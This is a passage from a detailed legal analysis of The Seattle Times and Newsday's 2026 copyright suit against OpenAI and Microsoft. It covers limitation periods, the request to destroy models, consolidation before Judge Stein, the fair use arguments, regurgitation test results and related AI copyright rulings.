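OpenAI may argue that even this was too late. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT-User, the crawler that fetches live pages, would obey robots.txt, according to PPC Land. It let publishers block its training crawler, GPTBot, the same way in August 2023, just over three years before the suit. If Newsday blocked either crawler before September 2023, OpenAI could cite the block as evidence that Newsday already suspected copying. OpenAI could make a similar argument against The Seattle Times, whose website was on the published list of WebText sources. But a publisher can block crawlers without knowing that anyone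 has copied its articles, and few newspapers were reading the technical files that came with language models in 2019.

The three-year limit is unlikely to bar the claims over recent models and retrieval. It runs separately for each act of copying, so the newspapers can sue over anything OpenAI copied after 4 September 2023, regardless of when they learned about the earlier copying. The uncertainty is mainly about GPT-4 and earlier models.

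### What destroying a model would involve

Deleting the newspapers' articles from a training dataset is fairly simple if OpenAI can find all the copies, but removing them from a finished model is much harder. Training on an article slightly changes a huge number of the model's numerical settings, and training on other texts changes the same settings again, so no separate group of settings holds Newsday's journalism.

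The most reliable method would be for OpenAI to train a replacement model from scratch on a dataset without the articles, but this would be expensive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI would also have to check any later models built from the old model or trained on its output.

Researchers have developed a cheaper method, called machine unlearning, that uses further training to make a model less likely to produce particular material. It doesn't reliably erase the material, and other researchers have recovered text that unlearning was supposed to remove. OpenAI could also filter ChatGPT's answers, as it has already done to block regurgitation. A filter can stop users from seeing a passage, but it doesn't change the model.

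Even a replacement model would probably contain the facts The Seattle Times uncovered about the 737 MAX, because thousands of other websites reported them. Copyright law does not entitle the newspaper to have those facts removed.

### Whether a judge would order it

The newspapers rely on section 503 of the Copyright Act, which allows a court to impound infringing copies during a case and, in a final judgment, to order their "destruction or other reasonable disposition". The court can do the same with equipment for making more copies, such as printing plates and master recordings.

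To have the models destroyed, The Seattle Times and Newsday would first have to defeat the fair use defence, at least for the copying done to train the models. They would then have to persuade the court that a model is either a copy of their articles or a modern equivalent of a printing plate. The 88-word Boeing passage would help with both arguments if the model produced it without searching the web. It is much weaker evidence about the thousands of other articles that nobody has shown a model can reproduce.

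Courts in Europe, whose decisions do not bind Stein, have disagreed about whether a model contains copies. In November 2025, the High Court in London decided that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the model did not store them. A week later, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI, finding that its models contained reproductions of song lyrics they had memorised.

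Under Section 503, a court "may" order destruction, so a judge could find infringement and still refuse. The Supreme Court requires a plaintiff seeking a permanent injunction to show that it faces irreparable harm, that money would not be enough, that the balance of hardship favours it and that the order would not harm the public interest. A judge would probably apply much the same test before ordering a model destroyed.

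The newspapers would struggle to show, as they claim, that no payment could fully repair the harm, because they complain that OpenAI did not buy a licence and point to its deals with other publishers. If a licence would have been acceptable, the court can order OpenAI to pay what one would have cost. The newspapers' better argument is that a chatbot could permanently take away readers and subscribers, a loss that would be hard to measure.

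Hardship and the public interest also weigh against destroying the models. More than a billion people use OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), and two newspapers' articles can only be a tiny part of the training data. A judge who wanted to do more than award damages could order OpenAI to delete the articles from its datasets, block them in ChatGPT's answers and leave them out of future models.

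The newspapers did not cite section 1203(b) of the DMCA, which lets a court order the "remedial modification" of a product involved in a CMI violation as an alternative to destroying it. That might suit a model better than section 503 does, although nobody yet knows how to remove every trace of an article from a model.

As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have ordered the destruction of a large language model for copyright infringement. Anthropic agreed in its settlement to destroy its pirated book files, but not the models it had trained. The closest American precedents come from privacy cases. The Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models in 2021, and the diet company WW to delete algorithms built on children's data in 2022. Both companies agreed to those terms, and their software was far less widely used than ChatGPT.

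The request to destroy the models is probably more useful to the newspapers as a bargaining tool than as a remedy. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, and even a small chance of losing its main products would worry investors. Destruction would not remove every copy, because anyone can download GPT-2 and the gpt-oss models, both named in the suit, and the newspapers ask only for the destruction of copies that OpenAI and Microsoft control.

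## How the suit joins the other news cases

Almost nothing has been reported about the suit's progress since 4 September. Reports up to early December 2026 do not say which judge has the case, whether it has joined the consolidated case, or whether OpenAI and Microsoft have answered the complaint or asked a judge to dismiss it. Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows copyright suits against AI companies, covered three later newspaper suits in its posts on Judge Stein up to 26 November, but not this one. Routine court orders often go unreported, so there may have been developments that these sources missed.

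It would be normal for OpenAI and Microsoft not to have responded yet. Plaintiffs in federal court have 90 days to formally deliver the complaint, which gave the newspapers until 3 December. Defendants then have 21 days to respond, or 60 days from the plaintiff's request if they agree to skip formal delivery. Judges often extend these deadlines, and Stein has put several similar suits on hold.

### Other publishers' suits

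The Seattle Times and Newsday sued during a rush of newspaper cases. In June 2026 a large group of print and digital publishers sued OpenAI and Microsoft, as Bryant (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Microsoft Sued for Mass Copyright Infringement by News Publisher Coalition*. This is probably the suit that Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*, attributes to more than 30 local newspaper companies with 400 titles between them. WikiHow and Editorial Perfil followed in August, though Abu-Fadel does not name either court. At least three more newspaper suits have begun since September.

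| Filed | Publishers | Defendants | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 September 2026 | The Seattle Times, Newsday | OpenAI, Microsoft | Federal court in Manhattan |
| 2 October 2026 | Emmerich Newspapers, Ojai Media, four Coopwood companies | OpenAI, Microsoft | Southern District of Mississippi |
| 8 October 2026 | USA Today Co. and 13 affiliated publishers | OpenAI | Federal court in New York |
| October or November 2026 | Boone Newsmedia | Microsoft, apparently with OpenAI | Southern District of Mississippi |

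USA Today's case covers 19 publications, including the Courier Journal in Louisville, according to Goodman and Sonka (2026) in *USA Today network, including Courier Journal, sue OpenAI*. The publishers allege that OpenAI trained on hundreds of thousands of their articles and that a recent model, GPT-5.6, reproduces them, according to PayAuthors' *USA Today and 13 other Gannett newspaper companies sue OpenAI* (2026). USA Today brings only three claims, the same three that remain in The New York Times's suit against OpenAI, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World. Stein's rulings on the Times's claims could therefore decide much of USA Today's case, but would leave more of the broader Seattle Times and Newsday suit unresolved.

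Emmerich owns small papers in Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas and says it is the only source of local news in most of its markets. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI, Microsoft Sued by Mississippi Papers Over ChatGPT* (2026), which works from the complaint, shows how much a small publisher can rely on evidence from earlier cases. Emmerich and its co-plaintiffs present no examples of ChatGPT regurgitating their own articles. They cite tests by The New York Times and others, and say OpenAI has since withdrawn the versions of ChatGPT that those publishers tested. Their evidence on training is more specific. They say an analysis of Common Crawl shows that tens of thousands of their articles were probably in the data for GPT-3. The Seattle Times and Newsday could run the same kind of analysis, since Common Crawl's files are public. Emmerich's group accuses only OpenAI of removing copyright information,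 while the Seattle Times and Newsday also make that claim against Microsoft, where it is weak.

Abu-Fadel put the number of publisher suits against OpenAI at more than a dozen on 7 September, so the three later ones bring it to at least 16. *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), from the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, counted 139 suits in the United States by all kinds of copyright owners against AI companies on 31 August, four days before The Seattle Times and Newsday sued. The same blog's *Latest U.S. Map of Copyright Suits v. AI companies* (2026) counted 90 on 10 March, so the total grew by about two suits a week.

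### How a Manhattan suit reaches Judge Stein

The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, which created the consolidated case, only moves suits between districts, so a suit that starts in Manhattan does not need the panel to transfer it. In its 2025 order, the panel noted that the news suits already in Manhattan "lack the multidistrict character" that the law requires for such a transfer.

Under the Manhattan court's own rules, a plaintiff can mark a new suit as related to an earlier one, and the judge with the earlier case decides whether to take it. The judge considers how far the facts overlap and whether separate judges would duplicate work or issue conflicting orders. If the judge declines, the court assigns the suit at random.

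Gracenote, which supplies data about films and television programmes, had sued OpenAI in Manhattan by March 2026, and by April Stein was managing its suit along with the others. He will very probably manage the Seattle Times and Newsday suit too, because the two papers accuse the same companies of much the same conduct. Their lawyer, Lance Koonce, also already helps lead the plaintiffs' side of the consolidated case.

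Emmerich's suit started in Mississippi, so it did need the panel to transfer it. The panel's clerk can issue a conditional transfer order, which takes effect unless a party objects within seven days. If a party objects, the panel's judges decide. Emmerich's suit had received a conditional order by late November, while Boone's was still in Mississippi, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World.

Where a suit is filed also affects where it goes to trial. In *Lexecon v. Milberg Weiss* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a judge who receives a case from another district for pretrial work cannot keep it for trial. Emmerich could therefore still get a Mississippi jury. The Seattle Times and Newsday filed in Manhattan, so Stein could preside over their trial.

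### The queue behind the older cases

If the suit joins the others, it will probably be stayed, or paused, for a while. In December 2025 Stein ordered California Newspapers Partnership, the lead plaintiff in the second Alden suit, to explain why its case should not wait for summary judgment in four older suits, those by The New York Times, the Daily News group, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept. California Newspapers and U.S. News & World Report both agreed to a stay (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *U.S. News & World Report, California Newspapers agree to stay lawsuits*, 2025).

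Encyclopaedia Britannica and Gracenote made similar agreements with OpenAI, which Stein approved on 21 April 2026. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein grants stay, putting on shelf copyright suits* (2026) quotes the Britannica terms, which stop all proceedings and deadlines until Stein decides the summary judgment motions in the active cases. Within 30 days of his rulings, the two sides must propose next steps. Either side can ask him to end the pause sooner for a good reason.

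The Seattle Times and Newsday sued more than four months after that order, on the day the summary judgment motions were due, so they have little chance of catching up with the older cases. Ziff Davis did catch up, but it had sued in April 2025, and Stein still paused its claims about models, such as o1, that were not already in the consolidated case. The two newspapers are suing over models as recent as GPT-6 Astra, so even if Stein let their case go ahead, he might pause the claims about the newer models.

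A stay would save the newspapers legal fees while better-funded publishers argued the main questions. The delay would not count against the three-year limit for suing over the copying in their complaint, because they have already filed it. But the newspapers say ChatGPT is taking readers from them now, and a stay would delay any order to stop it. A stay could easily last into 2027. Stein gave the five news plaintiffs until 25 November to seek summary judgment on retrieval and chatbot answers. The last reply is due on 18 December, and he has no fixed deadline for ruling.

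The parties can also settle during a stay. The Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its suit by signing an agreement with OpenAI, Tobitt reported. OpenAI has also signed India's two largest newspaper groups, in deals that could be worth about $5 million and $3 million a year. Microsoft has said it is willing to talk to The Seattle Times and Newsday.

### Shared evidence, separate claims

Joining the consolidated case would give the two newspapers access to evidence that other publishers have spent years obtaining. For example, the newspapers could use existing testimony from OpenAI's employees about how they built WebText, rather than have them explain it again. Koonce may have seen much of this evidence already, but courts usually restrict confidential documents to the case in which a company produced them, so a lawyer cannot simply use them in another client's suit.

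Each suit still keeps its own case number, claims and plaintiffs. Under Stein's first management order, from April 2025, every document in the consolidated case must state whether it relates to all the suits or only some. In *Gelboim v. Bank of America* (2015), the Supreme Court held that suits combined for pretrial work ordinarily remain separate. A plaintiff whose whole case has ended can therefore appeal without waiting for the other suits to end.

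The Seattle Times and Newsday would still have to prove ownership, copying and harm for their own articles. The New York Times's subscriber figures do little to explain why readers on Long Island cancelled Newsday.

### If OpenAI and Microsoft win

A ruling in another case that training on news articles is fair use would be a serious setback for the two newspapers, but it would not automatically end their suit. A court decision generally binds only the parties to the case, a rule the Supreme Court applied strictly in *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008).

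Greg Herrick, who owned one of the aeroplanes, sued the Federal Aviation Administration for the plans and lost. His friend Brent Taylor then used the same lawyer to sue for the same documents. The lower courts threw out Taylor's case, reasoning that Herrick had in effect already represented him. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that wanting the same result as Herrick and using the same lawyer did not bind Taylor to Herrick's defeat.

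The Court recognised six exceptions:

- The newcomer agreed to be bound by the earlier case.
- The newcomer has a particular legal relationship with the earlier party, such as having bought the property in dispute.
- Someone properly represented the newcomer in the earlier case, as in a class action.
- The newcomer controlled the earlier case.
- The newcomer is suing on behalf of the earlier loser.
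- A special law, such as bankruptcy law, prevents further suits.

None of these clearly applies to The Seattle Times and Newsday. The news suits are not class actions, and neither paper is known to have directed or paid for another publisher's case. Koonce's role would not be enough by itself, since Herrick and Taylor also shared a lawyer. The newspapers could give up this protection if they agreed to accept the result as a term of a stay. Britannica agreed to wait and then discuss how to proceed, but the published terms of its agreement include no promise to accept the result.

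*Taylor* protects the newspapers' right to argue their case, but Stein would still be the judge. He would be free to reach a different conclusion in their case, because one trial court's decision is not binding precedent even for the judge who wrote it, but he would want a reason. If he ruled for OpenAI because the five news plaintiffs had too little evidence of lost sales, the two newspapers could try to prove their losses with their own records. If he ruled that training is lawful whatever the effect on a newspaper's sales, they would have little left to argue about training except on appeal. A decision by the Second Circuit would bind Stein in all these suits.

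### If the news publishers win

A plaintiff can sometimes stop a defendant from disputing a point it lost in an earlier case, because the defendant has already had a chance to argue it. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979). Leo Shore, a shareholder, had sued Parklane over a misleading statement about a merger. Before his case reached trial, the Securities and Exchange Commission won a suit over the same statement. The Court held that Parklane could not dispute again whether the statement was misleading, even though a judge had decided the first case and Shore wanted a jury.

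The Seattle Times and Newsday could use *Parklane* in the same way if Stein made a final ruling that OpenAI's training was not fair use. But the issue must be the same in both cases, and the first court must have actually decided it and needed to do so to reach its judgment. How OpenAI assembled a dataset, or its purpose in training a model, could be the same for every newspaper. But fair use also depends partly on market harm, and harm to the market for The New York Times's articles is a separate question from harm to the market for Newsday's. OpenAI could also argue that a ruling about GPT-4 doesn't settle the question for GPT-6 Astra.

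Judges have broad discretion to refuse this shortcut. In *Parklane* the Supreme Court said they should generally refuse it if the later plaintiff could easily have joined the first case, since otherwise people would wait to see whether somebody else won. A judge could go either way on whether the two newspapers waited like this. OpenAI could argue that they did, since they sued nearly three years after The New York Times. The newspapers can reply that they sued before Stein ruled and took the risk that he would rule for OpenAI.

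The Court also warned against using a ruling if the defendant had little reason to fight the first case, lacked important procedural rights there, or had won other cases on the same point. OpenAI could hardly argue that it had little reason to fight the New York Times case. Conflicting results are a more realistic problem, because Stein is hearing several news suits and could rule for OpenAI in one and against it in another.

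A decision against OpenAI alone might not bind Microsoft. *Parklane* applies to a defendant that took part in the first case and lost on the same issue, so the newspapers would still have to prove Microsoft's own role.

The Seattle Times and Newsday would also have to wait for a final decision. If Stein found infringement but left damages for a jury, he could revise his ruling before the case ended, and OpenAI could settle with the other publishers before then. If he denied both sides' motions because important facts were in dispute, neither side could treat the point as settled, and the two papers might have to wait for someone else's trial.

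## The fair use dispute over training, September to December 2026

On 4 September 2026, the day The Seattle Times and Newsday sued, OpenAI, Microsoft and the five news plaintiffs all asked Judge Stein for summary judgment. OpenAI wants him to rule that training its models on news articles was fair use, and the news plaintiffs want him to rule that it was not. Microsoft asked for the same ruling as OpenAI, but for books as well as news, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*.

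The two sides opposed each other's motions on 23 October, and their final replies were due on 6 November. OpenAI and Microsoft will need the same defence against The Seattle Times and Newsday, whose largest claim is also about training.

### What the copying was for

The first factor is the purpose of the copying. OpenAI says that journalists write articles to engage human readers, while it used the articles to teach a model the patterns of language and facts about the world so that the model could write new text. OpenAI adds that The New York Times uses OpenAI's models through an internal tool called ChatExplorer and in advertising campaigns.

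In a 76-page brief on 23 October, the publishers argued that OpenAI and Microsoft used the articles for the same purpose as the publishers did, to deliver news to readers, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). In their own motion, they quoted Microsoft's lead lawyer as saying that chatbots "are actually designed to answer your question", while a search engine returns a list of links. MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026) reproduced the remark.

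OpenAI is describing what happens during training, while the publishers are describing the finished product. In its October brief, OpenAI accused the publishers of confusing the two, because ChatGPT discusses current news by browsing the web (PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises the argument). This argument works well for current news but less well for older reporting, such as The Seattle Times' 737 MAX investigation.

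The publishers also rely on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Warhol had based a portrait of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and the foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine. Goldsmith licensed her photographs to magazines too. The Supreme Court held that someone who copies for much the same commercial purpose as the original needs a further justification. The publishers say OpenAI and Microsoft have none, because the defendants' own experts admit that the models did not need news articles to generalise, meaning to handle tasks and language they had not seen before.

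OpenAI argues that its copying was justified because it provided a valuable public service without letting the public see its copies of the articles. It takes that wording from *Romanova v. Amilus* (2025), in which the Second Circuit ruled against the copier.

The experts' admission weakens the warning that AI development would suffer if companies had to pay for news, since a company could train its models without it. But the admission could also reduce what the publishers recover, because it is hard to claim a large share of OpenAI's profits for material its models could have been trained without. A model trained without newspapers could probably still write fluent English, but it would have less information about events that only newspapers covered.

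### Factual articles, copied whole

OpenAI has the easier case on the second factor, because news articles are published and mostly factual. The examples it cites from the publishers' lists include "Sports Results" from 13 July 1941, a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics and Colorado's snow totals for a day in October 2023. The publishers' argument on this factor would be stronger for the Boeing coverage than for most of what a newspaper prints, because a long investigation contains far more original writing than a table of snowfall. However, courts rarely decide fair use cases on this factor.

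The third factor is the amount copied, and the publishers point out that OpenAI copied their articles whole. OpenAI relies on *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the Google Books case. Google had scanned millions of complete books so that people could search them, and it showed users short snippets of the text. The Second Circuit found this to be fair use. It gave more weight to how much of a work the public could then read as a substitute than to how much the defendant had copied.

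Under that test, the third factor depends on how much of an article ChatGPT gives its users. Experts on both sides have tried to measure this.

### How often ChatGPT repeats articles

The figures below come from OpenAI's motion, including its description of the publishers' tests.

| Test | Who ran it | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | OpenAI's expert | 20 million ChatGPT logs | 24 verbatim matches, or 0.00012% |
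| Prompts about articles | OpenAI's expert | Over 68,000 outputs about 710 randomly selected articles | No matches |
| Adversarial prompts | OpenAI's expert | Over 9,400 prompts on 19 articles, one from each outlet | 2.3% of the text on average |
| Forced regurgitation | Experts for The New York Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis | Over 250 million prompts, some to non-public models | Partial matches for under 2.6% of articles, with under 4.4% of each extracted on average |

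Only the first test shows what ordinary users receive. Its rate was 1,200 matches per billion conversations. OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its models every week, so if each had one conversation, about 1,200 conversations a week would contain a match. With 10.8 million articles in the case, that is far too few matches for anyone to be using ChatGPT as a free copy of the newspaper.

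The publishers' experts found similar or lower rates in real conversations: 0.00011 per cent for The New York Times and the Daily News group, 0.00002 per cent for Ziff Davis, 0.000008 per cent for the Center for Investigative Reporting and 0.000002 per cent for The Intercept. The Intercept's rate is less than half a conversation in 20 million, so its expert must have searched a larger set, probably including the 88 million logs from before OpenAI installed its regurgitation filter. If so, even the unfiltered conversations contained very little of The Intercept's work.

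The publishers mainly object that OpenAI's deletions made the sample unrepresentative, as they argue in their sanctions motion (News Plaintiffs). If they are right, the true rate could be higher. A search for verbatim matches also misses close paraphrases, which can infringe too.

The longest verbatim passages OpenAI reports from the analyses of real chats are 29 and 43 words long. The Boeing passage is 88 words, about twice as long as the longer of these, but whoever obtained it had given the model the article's headline and web address.

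OpenAI's second test shows that asking ChatGPT about a typical article does not normally produce its text, but it doesn't rule out that some articles would be reproduced. By a standard statistical rule, finding nothing in 710 random articles is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 per cent, which would be about 45,000 articles in a pool of 10.8 million. If OpenAI's expert drew his 710 articles from that full pool, perhaps two in five had never been in the training data, based on OpenAI's count of the articles that the publishers' experts could trace.

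The third test involved about 500 prompts per article, including tricks that ordinary users would be unlikely to try. But it covered only 19 articles, and the average would still have been 2.3 per cent if the model had repeated 44 per cent of one article and nothing from the other 18. Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so they are more likely to have memorised a famous, widely copied investigation than one article picked at random from each outlet.

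The publishers' experts used 250 million prompts, and settings available only to software developers, to look for text the models had memorised, and they found some. An extract of 4.4 per cent from an 800-word article is about 35 words. The New York Times is suing over about six million articles, and if the models reproduced parts of 2.6 per cent of them, that would be more than 150,000 articles. These results support the publishers' argument that the models hold copies of some of their text. They are weak evidence of harm to sales, because nobody would send millions of prompts to read fragments of old articles.

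OpenAI compares the 4.4 per cent with the Google Books case, where the plaintiffs lost even though their researchers had extracted 16 per cent of a book. The comparison helps OpenAI on how much text reached the public. It does not rebut the publishers' argument about purpose, because Google used its copies to help people find books, while OpenAI used its copies to build a product that answers questions directly.

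None of these tests covers articles from The Seattle Times or Newsday. The results suggest what the two papers would probably find, but they will have to run their own tests.

### Traffic and subscriptions

The fourth factor is harm to the market for the articles. OpenAI's main evidence is a study by Avi Goldfarb, an economist it hired. He used data on individuals to test whether starting to use ChatGPT changed how often they visited the publishers' websites, and found no effect. He had too little individual data for the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept, so he looked at their overall traffic and again found no effect.

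Following individuals is a better method than comparing a website's total traffic before and after ChatGPT's release. Google's AI summaries reach people whether or not they use ChatGPT, so following individuals is more likely to separate the effects of the two. The Seattle Times and Newsday have not yet studied their own traffic this way.

But people choose whether to use ChatGPT. If those who started using it were becoming more interested in the news anyway, their extra visits could hide visits lost to the chatbot. The study also measures website visits, not subscriptions or licence fees. The fourth factor covers harm to potential markets, so a finding about ChatGPT's first few years does not rule out harm later.

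OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticised Goldfarb but took no measurements of their own to show that ChatGPT had reduced traffic. The publishers answer that they do not have to, because the burden of proof is on the defendants. The Second Circuit took much the same view in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), a case about a website that lent out scanned books. The book publishers had no data showing lost sales, but the court was willing to infer harm because free copies competed with paid ones. That inference is harder to draw for ChatGPT, which seldom outputs a copy.

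OpenAI also points to the publishers' finances. The New York Times passed 12 million subscribers in 2025, and Ziff Davis's revenue grew by 3.5 per cent that year. Neither figure shows how the companies would have done without ChatGPT, and both are even weaker evidence about a regional paper. The Alden dailies would be a closer comparison for The Seattle Times and Newsday, but the public version of OpenAI's motion redacts their subscription figures. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* noted that redactions cover much of what each side considers its strongest material.

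OpenAI also argues that the articles are "literally, old news". More than 95 per cent of the New York Times articles in the case predate OpenAI's founding in 2015, and OpenAI says a chatbot that can provide information from them does not reduce demand for today's paper. This argument is persuasive about subscriptions, but publishers can also sell old news. OpenAI itself bought rights to the Associated Press archive back to 1985.

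OpenAI's broadest argument would apply even if ChatGPT had taken readers away from the publishers. The publishers' experts say that ChatGPT replaces news by satisfying demand for information. OpenAI replies that nobody owns the information, so losing readers that way does not count against fair use. The Google Books court gave the example of a student who wants to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio and finds the year in a snippet. The book's author may lose a sale, but only because the student wanted a fact, which the author does not own.

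That reasoning could seriously weaken The Seattle Times and Newsday's case, since much of the harm they allege involves readers getting the substance of a story from a chatbot.

In September, OpenAI told the court in the wider litigation that the plaintiffs' lawyers had paid for a key study without disclosing the payment. The court granted OpenAI's motion on 6 October, and the plaintiffs withdrew the study. In its public account, OpenAI does not name the study or say whether news publishers or book authors had cited it. Parties commonly pay experts, as OpenAI pays Goldfarb, but they need to disclose the payment to the other side.

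### Whether lost licence fees count

The publishers say OpenAI also harmed the market for licences to train on their work. In a filing on 28 September, they argued that such licences already exist and that the fees are small compared with what AI developers spend, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026).

This argument can easily become circular. Anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a possible fee, so if every missing fee counted as harm, the fourth factor would always favour the owner. But a publisher is entitled to a fee only if the use was not fair, which is what the court must decide.

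The Second Circuit has counted lost licence fees against fair use in some markets but not others. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), scientists at an oil company photocopied journal articles for their files. The court counted the lost fees because publishers already had a workable system for selling photocopying rights. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a publisher reproduced concert posters at a small size in a history of the Grateful Dead. The court found this use transformative and refused to count the lost fees, even though the publisher had tried to buy a licence.

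If Stein finds that training was transformative, *Bill Graham* would make it hard for the publishers to rely on lost licence fees. If he finds that it was not, OpenAI's deals with more than a dozen publishers would be good evidence that a licensing market exists.

Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, argues in his *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that the deals may not show a broader market for training rights, because a licence may give a company access to material or help it avoid a lawsuit. He also considers it impossible to license content on the scale of the whole internet. The Human Consent Foundation and Creative Artists Agency, a talent agency, told Stein that training licences are workable.

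Sag is probably right that nobody could negotiate with the owner of every web page, but that is a poor reason not to pay a newspaper that has a licensing department. OpenAI could have bought licences from large publishers and relied on fair use for everything else. The distinction between access and training rights is a bigger problem for the newspapers, because publishers could keep selling the right to display current articles even if AI companies could train on them without paying.

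### Market dilution

Market dilution is a broader theory of harm, under which a company can harm the market for a work by training on it and then letting people produce large amounts of competing text, even if none of that text copies the original. Judge Chhabria set it out in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit by authors whose books Meta used to train its Llama models. He thought the theory would often defeat a fair use defence, but he ruled for Meta because the authors had barely argued it and had no useful evidence for it.

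The US Copyright Office had supported a similar idea in a report the month before the *Kadrey* ruling. Judge William Alsup, in the same federal court as Chhabria, had rejected it two days before the ruling. He compared the argument to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing works.

The news plaintiffs are trying to provide the evidence that was missing in *Kadrey*. They say generating a million articles costs $6,800, or less than a cent each. That figure is plausible because OpenAI has charged software developers $10 per million tokens for text from GPT-4o, and at that price $6,800 buys a million articles of roughly 500 words.

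The figure shows how little it would cost to flood the market, but not that anyone has done so or that readers and advertisers left newspapers as a result. To show that, the publishers would need evidence, for example, that machine-written sites have pushed the newspapers' articles down the search results or that advertisers have moved to those sites.

The theory also fits some kinds of journalism better than others. A model can write large numbers of product reviews, recipes and travel guides from its training, but it can't accurately describe last night's council meeting on Long Island unless someone has reported on it and the model has access to the report. If a website uses AI to rewrite a Newsday scoop within minutes, Newsday may well lose readers, but the rewriting depends far more on access to the new story than on training on old ones.

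The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports OpenAI in this case and Anthropic in a similar one, where it filed the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). It objects to the market dilution theory, arguing that copyright protects what an author wrote, not the author's share of the market. On that view, new articles that copy nobody's expression are lawful competition, however many there are.

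Sag argues that individual rights are a poor fit for a "speculative" harm that falls on writers collectively. If AI-written articles flooded the market for gardening columns, every gardening columnist would suffer, including those whose work OpenAI never copied. Removing one newspaper's columns from the training data would hardly reduce the number of AI-written articles. Sag accepts, however, that "indirect expressive substitution" could count as harm in appropriate circumstances.

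The market dilution theory matters to publishers because it would let them count harm from AI-generated text that does not infringe. Without it, they need proof that ChatGPT replaces their actual writing, and the regurgitation studies provide little of it.

### Rulings in other AI cases

| Case | Court | Copied material | Result on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Federal court in San Francisco, June 2025 | Books, for the Claude models | Fair use |
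| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Federal court in San Francisco, June 2025 | Books, for the Llama models | Fair use on the evidence in that case |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Third Circuit appeals court, September 2026 | Summaries of legal points, for a search engine | Not fair use |
| *Concord v. Anthropic* | Federal court in San Jose | Song lyrics, for the Claude models | No decision yet |

None of these courts can bind Stein, but he will have to explain why he agrees or disagrees with them.

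In *Bartz*, Alsup called training "among the most transformative" uses that people would see in their lifetimes. He also found it fair for Anthropic to scan books it had bought, but not to build a permanent library from pirated copies, as Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains. Anthropic later settled, so no appeals court reviewed his reasoning.

*Bartz* differs importantly from the news cases because the authors did not claim that Claude's answers infringed their books, while the news publishers complain about answers as well as training. Alsup's distinction between lawful and pirated copies could also matter if a newspaper proved that OpenAI got around its paywall. In its October brief, OpenAI denied bypassing paywalls and said it had used a blocklist to filter out the news plaintiffs' websites, PayAuthors reported. It is not known whether the blocklist ever included The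 Seattle Times or Newsday.

The Third Circuit issued the publishers' best precedent on 29 September, after they had filed their motion. It ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* described the decision as the first American appeals court ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

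Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in court opinions. Ross hired a company to produce about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions, rated by how well they answered it. The memo writers took many of the questions from the headnotes. Ross used the memos to teach its software which passages answer which questions. The outcome of the case depended on 2,243 headnotes that the trial judge found Ross had copied.

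In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, the court considered the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and had used its headnotes for a very similar purpose. Ross had advertised against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

OpenAI says the Ross case is different from its own, and the differences are substantial. Ross built a single product to replace a single rival, and its software did not generate new text. ChatGPT writes text on almost any subject, and news is only one of its uses.

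But *Ross* helps the publishers a good deal, because Ross lost even though its search engine showed users only passages from court opinions, which nobody owns, and never Westlaw's headnotes. If Stein found the reasoning in *Ross* persuasive, OpenAI could not win simply by showing that ChatGPT rarely repeats an article.

In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance contends that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. The group represents authors who want their work to circulate widely, and it supports OpenAI in the case before Stein. Ross could still ask the Supreme Court to review the decision.

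*Concord v. Anthropic* may produce the next ruling. Music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics, and the company argues that training on them was fair use and that users are responsible for any lyrics Claude produces (PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026)). Like the news cases, the dispute involves both training and outputs.

Judge Eumi Lee seemed open to Anthropic's fair use defence at a hearing on 21 October, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. On 4 November a California federal judge dismissed music publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs but let them try again, as Law360 reported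 in *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. That ruling appears to belong to a separate suit. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I* page lists the fair use opinion as pending.

### The Justice Department's filing

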